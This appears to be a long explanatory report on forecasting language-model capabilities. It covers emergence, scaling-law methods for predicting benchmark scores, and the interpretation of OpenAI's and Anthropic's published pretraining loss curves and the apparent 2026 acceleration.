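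Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured this directly in over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test text. Typically, a token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the timing of these drops was enough to reproduce the slope of the smooth overall curve. The average loss can therefore follow a power law even when the loss on nearly every token drops suddenly.

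Some tokens also matter far more than others to a given task. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens counted as "key". Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the rest had almost none. The tasks involved long texts, according to *When Mean CE Fails* (2026), so the share of key tokens may differ on other tasks. That paper also describes the opposite problem, in which a few very badly predicted tokens can dominate the average loss.

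*Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found that models with the same average loss on text from benchmark tasks could get quite different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Weighting each token's loss by its importance made the scores easier to predict. But the weights were fitted to known scores, so the method requires models that can already do the task to some extent.

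Learning a token isn't the same as acquiring an ability, but there is some evidence that abilities can also appear suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each from different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs. It came earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smallest models never made it.

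Probability is not an entirely fair measure here because it is an exponential of the loss and can exaggerate a steady improvement. Baherwani and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence by identifying a mechanism. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the new attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

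Chance may also explain some of the jumps between model sizes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) replaced the final layer of a half-billion-parameter model with random values and trained the model further, repeating the process 80 times. Some runs scored near zero on MMLU because the model hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Others scored 25% or more, with a gap between the two groups. The gap remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the metric hadn't created it. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs succeeded.

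Developers normally train one model at each size. Even if the chance of success rises gradually with size, results from one run per size can still jump from failure to success. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should predict both the probability that a run acquires the ability and how well it performs if it does. No one knows whether luck between runs matters in the largest models, because training one 80 times would cost too much.

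### What the mirage argument proves

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a score can jump while the underlying improvement is gradual, and that this happened in at least some well-known cases. They acknowledge in the paper that they did not show it always happens. The publicity went further, with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reporting Schaeffer as suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent abilities.

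Later evidence doesn't support going that far. The bend that Du and colleagues found and the gap between runs that Zhao and colleagues found both remain when the metric changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that anyone claiming emergence should first specify what is being scaled, which questions the test contains and how it measures success, and only then ask whether a new mechanism has formed. By that standard, GPT-3's jump in arithmetic looks mostly like an effect of scoring, while the repetition task has a plausible mechanism behind it.

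The practical lesson of the mirage paper for forecasters is to look for partial progress, because a metric that gives credit for it can detect improvement in models too weak to finish a task.

But people usually need the whole task done, and an addition with nine digits right out of ten is wrong. When a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the share of ten-step tasks it finishes rises from 35% to 90%. At 35%, a user has to check everything and redo most of it, whereas at 90% they might hand over the work and check it lightly. The model can therefore become useful quite suddenly, even if everything inside it improved gradually.

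The steep part of the curve also magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts 95% success per step, give or take three percentage points. The predicted success rate for a task with ten independent steps then ranges from 43% to 82%.

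## Can benchmark scores be predicted from smaller or earlier models?

Benchmark scores can often be predicted from smaller or earlier models to within a few percentage points, as long as the developer trains the new model in the same way as the old ones and doesn't use vastly more compute. Errors grow when the developer changes the training data or method, as usually happens between one released model and the next.

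Researchers have tried four main approaches. The first is to predict a model's loss from its compute, and then its score from its loss. The second is to predict the score directly from compute. The third is to infer a few underlying abilities from the scores of many public models. The fourth is to build a predictor from past training runs or from how a model processes correct solutions.

A reported prediction error is hard to interpret without knowing how far the target model was from the models used in the fit. Interpolation predicts the score of a model within the range already tested. Extrapolation within one recipe predicts the score of a larger model with the same kind of data, architecture and training. Extrapolation to a new recipe predicts the score of a model that also differs in those respects, and is usually the hardest of the three.

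### Equal steps, unequal gains

A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a curve of scores against compute or ability tends to flatten at both ends. Many forecasters use the logistic function for this S shape:

$$p = \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the score and $x$ is its logit, which has no upper or lower limit. Adding 2.2 to the logit multiplies the odds of success by about nine, which raises a score of 1% to only 8%, a score of 10% to 50%, and a score of 50% to 90%.

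A straight line through the scores can therefore be badly wrong. Someone who saw a model go from 1% to 8% might expect the next one to reach 15%, but another step of 2.2 on the logistic curve gives 45%. But scores near the bottom of that curve give little information about where the steep part begins.

### From compute to loss to score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of small models and fitted two curves to them. One curve predicts the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, as the Chinchilla formula does. They mainly used the task loss, which covers only the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. The other curve converts that loss into a score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives its usual form:

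$$\text{score} \approx a \cdot \sigma\big(b(L - l_0)\big) + c$$

$L$ is the loss and $l_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve. The constant $c$ is the floor, often the score from guessing, and $a$ is the height of the curve above it. The slope $b$ is negative because a lower loss means a higher score. A forecaster has to fit all four constants again for each new combination of benchmark and kind of model.

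Bhagia and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens with an average error of 3.8 percentage points, and those of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens with an average error of 4.2. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, the predictions were within two points of the actual scores. The predictions were less accurate on two sets of school science questions, where the method overestimated the loss and therefore underestimated the scores.

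An error in the loss matters more near the middle of the curve than near the top. If $b$ is −5 (an invented value) and scores can run from 0% to 100%, an error of 0.05 in the loss changes a predicted score of 50% by about six points, but one of 95% by only about one point.

### From compute straight to score

Researchers at Apple tried to avoid this build-up of errors by leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used this formula:

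$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is the benchmark score, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants fitted to each benchmark. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, for example, a model that scores 50% would reach about 65% with ten times the compute and 76% with a hundred times. The formula resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, but it takes the log of the overall score instead of averaging logs over individual problems.

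On multiple-choice tests, guessing earns some points, so the team first rescaled the scores:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, so its score on this scale would be about 25%. The formula assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. Since some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers, the paper also gives a version with a maximum score below 100%.

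The Apple team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They used 20 tokens per parameter for the main test, fitted the formula to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. A second table in the paper gives the average as 1.5 points. Two-step methods fitted to the same experiments had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, depending on the curve used to turn loss into a score.

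Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors of over 30 points when they predicted scores in a single step from model size and data. Their target models also used much more training compute than Apple's, roughly $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ and $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The Apple result shows that a direct formula can work for short extrapolations, but not that it works better than predicting loss first for long ones.

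The Apple team also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy, so the method needs models that can already do the task a little. When the team trained on general web text alone, the formula still fitted eight of the benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics fell to about chance. A forecast made with one data mix would not have worked for the other.

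### Written answers and repeated attempts

Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to tasks in which a model has to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied such tasks using Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested saved versions of each model on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from the harder MATH benchmark. Their measure was pass-at-$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. One of their formulas was

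$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

The constants change with the number of attempts. A second version replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, and a third uses the probability the model gives to a reference solution.

They then hid the result of the model that used the most compute and tried to predict it from models that used less. For one or 100 attempts, the compute formula worked only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was a factor of about 30. At best, the error was about 10% of the negative log of the pass rate. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true pass rate of 1% would be between 0.6% and 1.6%.

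The reference-solution formula's constants were much steadier than the others' and barely changed even when the fit used models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. This makes the formula attractive for long-range forecasts. However, it predicted the final score only about as well as the other formulas, and a forecaster must still predict what probability a model that doesn't exist yet will assign to the reference solution.

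The fitted constants are not real limits. With few attempts per problem, $E_0$ was about 2 on GSM8K, which would cap the pass rate at about 14% however much compute a developer used. GPT-4, with different training data and prompting, scored far above that. $E_0$ also depends on the number of attempts, and fell to roughly zero by 100 attempts.

Some tasks are too hard for small models even with many attempts. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints of varying strength to the questions. With enough help, small models that score zero on the original test can score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger. The method fits one formula for accuracy based on compute and hint level, then sets the hint level to zero to predict how a larger model will do unaided. A fit to the same models' unaided scores overestimated progress. Using hints is a promising way to forecast performance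 on the kind of problem OpenAI had to leave out of its HumanEval forecast.

### Learning from many public models

Training a family of models just to fit a curve is expensive, and most families have only three to five sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 public base models from 21 families. It found that three combinations of standard benchmark scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, close to an overall average, captured nearly 80%, and the other two put more weight on reasoning and programming.

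Their method then links compute to abilities and abilities to a new task:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad E_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)$$

For model $m$, $S_m$ is the set of three ability scores, $C_m$ is the training compute, and $E_m$ is the error rate on the new task. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how well model family $f$ turns compute into ability. $\beta$ and $\alpha$ describe the task and are the same for every family.

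In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP) and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger models. The test included four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent, among them three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The predictions followed smooth S-curves and had a much lower squared error than predictions from compute alone, even when the fitted models did poorly on the task. With 77 models instead of five, some apparent jumps turned out to be steep but continuous. In May 2024 the researchers registered formulas for predicting the scores of future models. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for the emergent tasks remained accurate.

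Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps, by fitting the formula to weaker models. GPT-4 had no official compute figure, so they estimated its abilities from its scores on seven ordinary benchmarks. Predicting one score from others is useful when a test is expensive to run, but it requires a finished model. For an untrained model, a forecaster would have to start from compute, and a new model family may convert compute into ability at a different rate.

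### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and describes each model's ability with a single number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

In this formula, $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, not its compute. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Exam designers use the same kind of formula, from item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

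Overlapping results put all the models on one scale. Suppose models X and Y took an easy test, and models Y and Z took a hard one. Y's two scores show roughly how much harder the second test is, so X and Z can be compared even though they share no test. The real calculation estimates every ability, difficulty and slope at once. It doesn't use release dates or compute.

Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian fit that gives a 90% range for each model. A model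 needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
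| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score by 2.2 on the logit scale takes about 28 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 10 on ARC-AGI, so the same uncertainty about a future model's ECI produces a wider range of predicted scores on ARC-AGI. If a forecaster expects an ECI of 150, give or take five points, the formula gives a range of 49% to 68% on WeirdML and 48% to 88% on ARC-AGI.

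Ho and colleagues checked the formula against the scores used to fit it. It explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for all those with more than 25. This tests only interpolation, but the result is fairly good for a formula that rates each model with a single number. One number can't represent a model with unusual strengths, though. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

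Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first and most of the scores are on the flat bottom of the curve. If so, forecasts would predict success on new, hard benchmarks later than it happens. Ratings can also shift when Epoch AI adds data, even for models whose own scores haven't changed, and developers can inflate their models' ratings by tuning them for popular benchmarks.

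### The best score at a given compute

Post-training makes models with the same pretraining compute perform very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked how well a developer could do with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of how well the average developer does. They used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones from open models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at any level of compute:

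$$q(C) = y_0 + H\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C)$$

$y_0$ is the curve's floor, $H$ is its height, and $a$ and $\beta$ set its position and slope. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

To test whether these limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, new models kept exceeding the old limit. They compared only models within the same range of compute, so the test extrapolated to later models but not to compute outside that range.

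The two-point figure is an error in the share of models that fall under the curve, not in the score itself. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in that share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so by this measure knowing the compute helped only modestly.

The results also suggest that a forecast based on pretraining is most likely to fail on mathematics and instruction following. Base models scored far below the best post-training results on these tasks, which leaves room for a better post-training method to make the forecast obsolete. There was much less room on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where base models were already close to the best scores reached after post-training.

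### Predictors that learn from past runs

All these formulas assume a shape for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a training run from its beginning, without a fixed formula. The network had 19.5 million parameters and learned from 144 runs of open models, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. It predicts a new run's later scores from the scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

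The neural network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predicted scores from the average loss. The researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. But the neural network also had an advantage, because it was given the early scores of the run it was predicting. A version given only those scores, without token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement. So most of the improvement came from replacing a fixed curve with a flexible predictor that uses the run's own history, and only a little came from the token-level detail that the average loss hides.

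The network also gave reasonable estimates of uncertainty. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. It predicted scores on tasks it had never seen about as well as on tasks it had seen. However, all the tasks were classification tasks, and the method can't be used until a fifth of the training is done.

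Another way to get more information from a weak model is to show it a correct solution, because a model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the right steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, did this with solutions written by strong AI models. At each token, they recorded statistics such as how uncertain the tested model's prediction was and whether the solution's next token was among its top predictions. They combined ten of these statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 "proxy metrics".

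They used the metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. They chose the combination of metrics using four benchmarks and tested it on two others. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the models by loss on general web text gave only 0.36. The tested models included those used to choose the combination, so the result is stronger evidence that the method works on new benchmarks than that it works on new models. Even a correct ranking doesn't predict any model's score.

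Patel and colleagues predicted benchmark scores by extending trends from early in a training run to a point with 18 times as much compute. Their proxies had roughly half the error of the alternatives. The proxies also ranked 25 sets of training data for a one-billion-parameter model as well as direct testing did, using about 10,000 times less compute. This helps developers choosing what to train, who often need only to know which option is better.

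### How often is there a trend to extend?

Successful forecasts may make benchmark scores seem more predictable than they are if researchers choose benchmarks that improve smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

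The other 61% may still be predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for a relationship that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, though Ruan and colleagues predicted some rises of that kind. Lourie, Hu and Cho's results do show that a forecaster can't assume a trend exists before checking.

Small changes in set-up also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores for one group's models followed a clean trend while scores for another's rose and fell, possibly because the groups used different numbers of answer options. On CoQA, a reading test, switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) adds that a score depends on the benchmark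 version, the prompt, the inference compute and the scoring method. If these change between the old results and the new one, even a perfect forecast of the model can miss the published score.

Poor tuning of the small models may explain some of the difficulty. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each size. When they picked the best of only four or 16 combinations, they couldn't fit a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. However, the study predicted loss, not benchmark scores, and the researchers still warn that small errors build up when the curve is extended.

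### When the recipe changes

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* provides the clearest comparison between predicting scores for a larger model in the same family and for models from other families. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula based on compute and prompt length to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, then used it to predict scores for the 70-billion-parameter version and four models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Averaged over arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation, the error was 1.9 points for the larger Llama and 6.8 for the other families.

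| Method | What the forecaster needs | Target | Average error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps, Bhagia and colleagues | Small models and their task loss | Two larger models | 3.8 and 4.2 |
| Direct, Krajewski and colleagues | Compute and scores of smaller models | Same recipe, up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 or 2.0 |
| Direct, Montgomery and colleagues | Compute, prompt length and scores of two Llama sizes | A larger Llama | 1.9 |
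| Same formula | Same | Other model families | 6.8 |
| Observational, Ruan and colleagues | Standard benchmark scores of many models | Stronger models, including new families | Reported as squared error |
| Neural network, Hu and colleagues | First 20% of the run | Rest of the run, including new families | 1.99 |
| Logistic curve, Hu and colleagues | True future loss | Same runs | 3.56 |

The errors in the table come from different benchmarks, so small differences between rows aren't evidence that one method is better than another. The effect of changing the recipe is harder to dismiss, and Hu and colleagues also found it. Even with the true loss supplied, their logistic curves had about four times as much error on new model families as on repeat runs of familiar models.

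The formula's largest error in the Llama experiment was on Gemma 2 2B, which scored 26 points higher on common-sense reasoning than predicted. That model was trained with less compute than any of the Llama models used to fit the formula, so extrapolating to a larger scale can't explain the error.

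## Did larger pretraining keep improving models after GPT-4?

Larger pretraining kept improving models after GPT-4, but at OpenAI the improvement almost stalled for nearly three years, then resumed quickly in 2026. Benchmark scores alone can't show this because developers change their post-training with nearly every release. The base model's loss is a cleaner measure because it doesn't depend on post-training, but the leading companies rarely published it before November 2026.

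### GPT-4.5 and the belief in a plateau

In 2024 and 2025, Raschka thought that pretraining still worked, while many others thought it had reached a plateau. In his view, pretraining had become boring and reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as a larger model without reasoning training, looked like evidence for the plateau. Less than six months later, GPT-5 replaced it and several other models as the default in ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's biggest model, so making models larger seemed to have stopped improving them.

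GPT-4.5 looks better in figures published later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the losses of several OpenAI models next to their scores on AECI, a capability index that, like the ECI, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. GPT-4.5 was better on both measures than GPT-4o, the smaller model that OpenAI was offering at the time, with a loss of about 0.876 compared with 0.904 and a score of 137 compared with 127. But o1, an OpenAI reasoning model with the same loss as GPT-4o, scored 142.5. Larger pretraining had improved the model, but reasoning training had improved a smaller one more.

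### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5, partly to propose that developers agree on limits based on them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

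Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The table combines figures from oaoage and from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Its last column, $e^{-\text{loss}}$, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token.

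| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little change in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, where loss was lower. On his reading, loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. Loss then dropped sharply by GPT-6.2, and it is lower still in an unreleased internal model.

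Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, joined at a break in February 2026. They left the internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. At these rates, the typical probability of the right token grew by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

The "seven times" figure is uncertain. METR puts the range at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). With so few models, one or two can shift either line. Progress was also uneven during the period the slow line covers. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year.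 OpenAI's record therefore looks more like a drop, a long flat stretch and another drop than a slow decline followed by a fast one.

### Is the break real?

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A small test set is less of a problem than a small sample in an opinion poll, because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss for all of them. The results could still be misleading if newer models had trained on more text that resembled the test set.

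Ord has also raised the objection that the test text is code, which developers now focus on more when training their models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against it. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, although losses on individual datasets correlated less well. This makes it less likely that a focus on code explains the whole drop, but OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of those 19 models did. Separate losses for several kinds of text would be more convincing. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures loss separately in 546 domains, because a single held-out set combines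 many kinds of language into one number.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can also distort a loss curve. Two models with different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a loss per token doesn't mean the same thing for both. Dividing by the average length of a token removes this problem:

$$\text{loss per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\text{bytes per token}}$$

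A byte holds one English letter or one character of most computer code. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.70 per token and its tokens average 3.2 bytes. A's loss is 0.200 per byte and B's is 0.219, so B is worse despite its lower loss per token.

On a file of 12,800 bytes, A has to predict 3,200 tokens, with a total loss of 2,560, and B has to predict 4,000, with a total loss of 2,800. B's loss per token is lower because its tokens are shorter and leave less to predict, but it has to predict more of them. In Pachocki's terms, A is the better compressor, because it could shrink the file to about 3.6% of its original size and B only to about 3.9%. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of online notes, points out that a developer can lower a model's perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary.

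OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The change can't have caused the break, because it came almost two years too early. If anything, it may have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, which tends to make tokens longer and raise the loss on each one. If GPT-4o's tokens were 3% longer than GPT-4's on this code (an invented figure), its loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.878 on GPT-4's scale. The tokenizer change would then have hidden an improvement nearly as large as the one the published losses show for GPT-4.5.

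The break is probably real, though its exact size isn't reliable. A later switch to shorter tokens could lower the loss without any real improvement, but tokens would have to become about 14% shorter to explain the whole drop from 0.88 to 0.76, and OpenAI's last known change made them longer.

### What caused it

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. gw says it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the codename of a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break came at about the same time as this model. The next big drop followed five or six months later, which was enough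 time for another large training run, since outsiders estimate that these take three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 fit this account well. If GPT-5.5 only matched the loss that GPT-4.5 had reached about a year earlier, the first part of the 2026 improvement only returned models to that level. The loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. This is well above METR's rate for the slow period and well below its rate for the fast one.

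Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to recent internal models. Only the shapes of different companies' curves are comparable. Each company tests on its own data in its own units, so a lower loss doesn't mean that a company has the better model.

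If a shared discovery had caused the acceleration, OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves should bend about equally. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Most of the sharpness of OpenAI's bend therefore seems to come from its earlier plateau. Anthropic never seems to have had a plateau, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's didn't reflect a general limit on pretraining. Delays at OpenAI can't explain the milder bend in Anthropic's curve.

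Better algorithms may be part of that explanation. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If all the models lay on one curve, scale would account for the improvement, but if the newer ones lay below the curve of the older ones, OpenAI would be getting more from each unit of compute. No such chart is public. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

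The corrected Chinchilla formula also suggests that compute alone didn't produce the improvement. On DeepMind's training text, it puts a well-balanced model with GPT-4's compute at a loss of about 1.90, only 4% above the floor of 1.82. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Under the formula, no amount of compute could produce a 16% fall on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods. But OpenAI's loss was measured on code, which has a different floor, probably a lower one, so this is only weak evidence.

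AI may also have sped up the research itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) interprets an earlier METR report as showing that AI labour has made AI research about twice as fast. Even if all of that speedup went into pretraining, doubling the pace would turn a fall of 0.022 a year into one of 0.044, not 0.156. Also, if Spud contained two years of research, much of that work dates from 2024 and early 2025, when models were far less useful as researchers. AI assistance could matter more for models trained in late 2026, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of a break in February.

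The best-supported of these explanations is a combination of delayed scale-ups and a backlog of research, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. If most of the drop in loss came from catching up, a forecaster shouldn't expect the loss to keep falling by 0.156 a year, because a company can only clear its backlog once.

### What a lower loss buys

So far, the faster fall in loss has not come with the faster progress on other measures that it should bring. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index has a break when the loss trend changed. This is odd, because a rough calculation implies a large gain. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o on AECI with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall from 0.876 to 0.76 would add about 41 points, or two and a half years of progress at the 16.6 points a year Epoch AI has measured for the best models.

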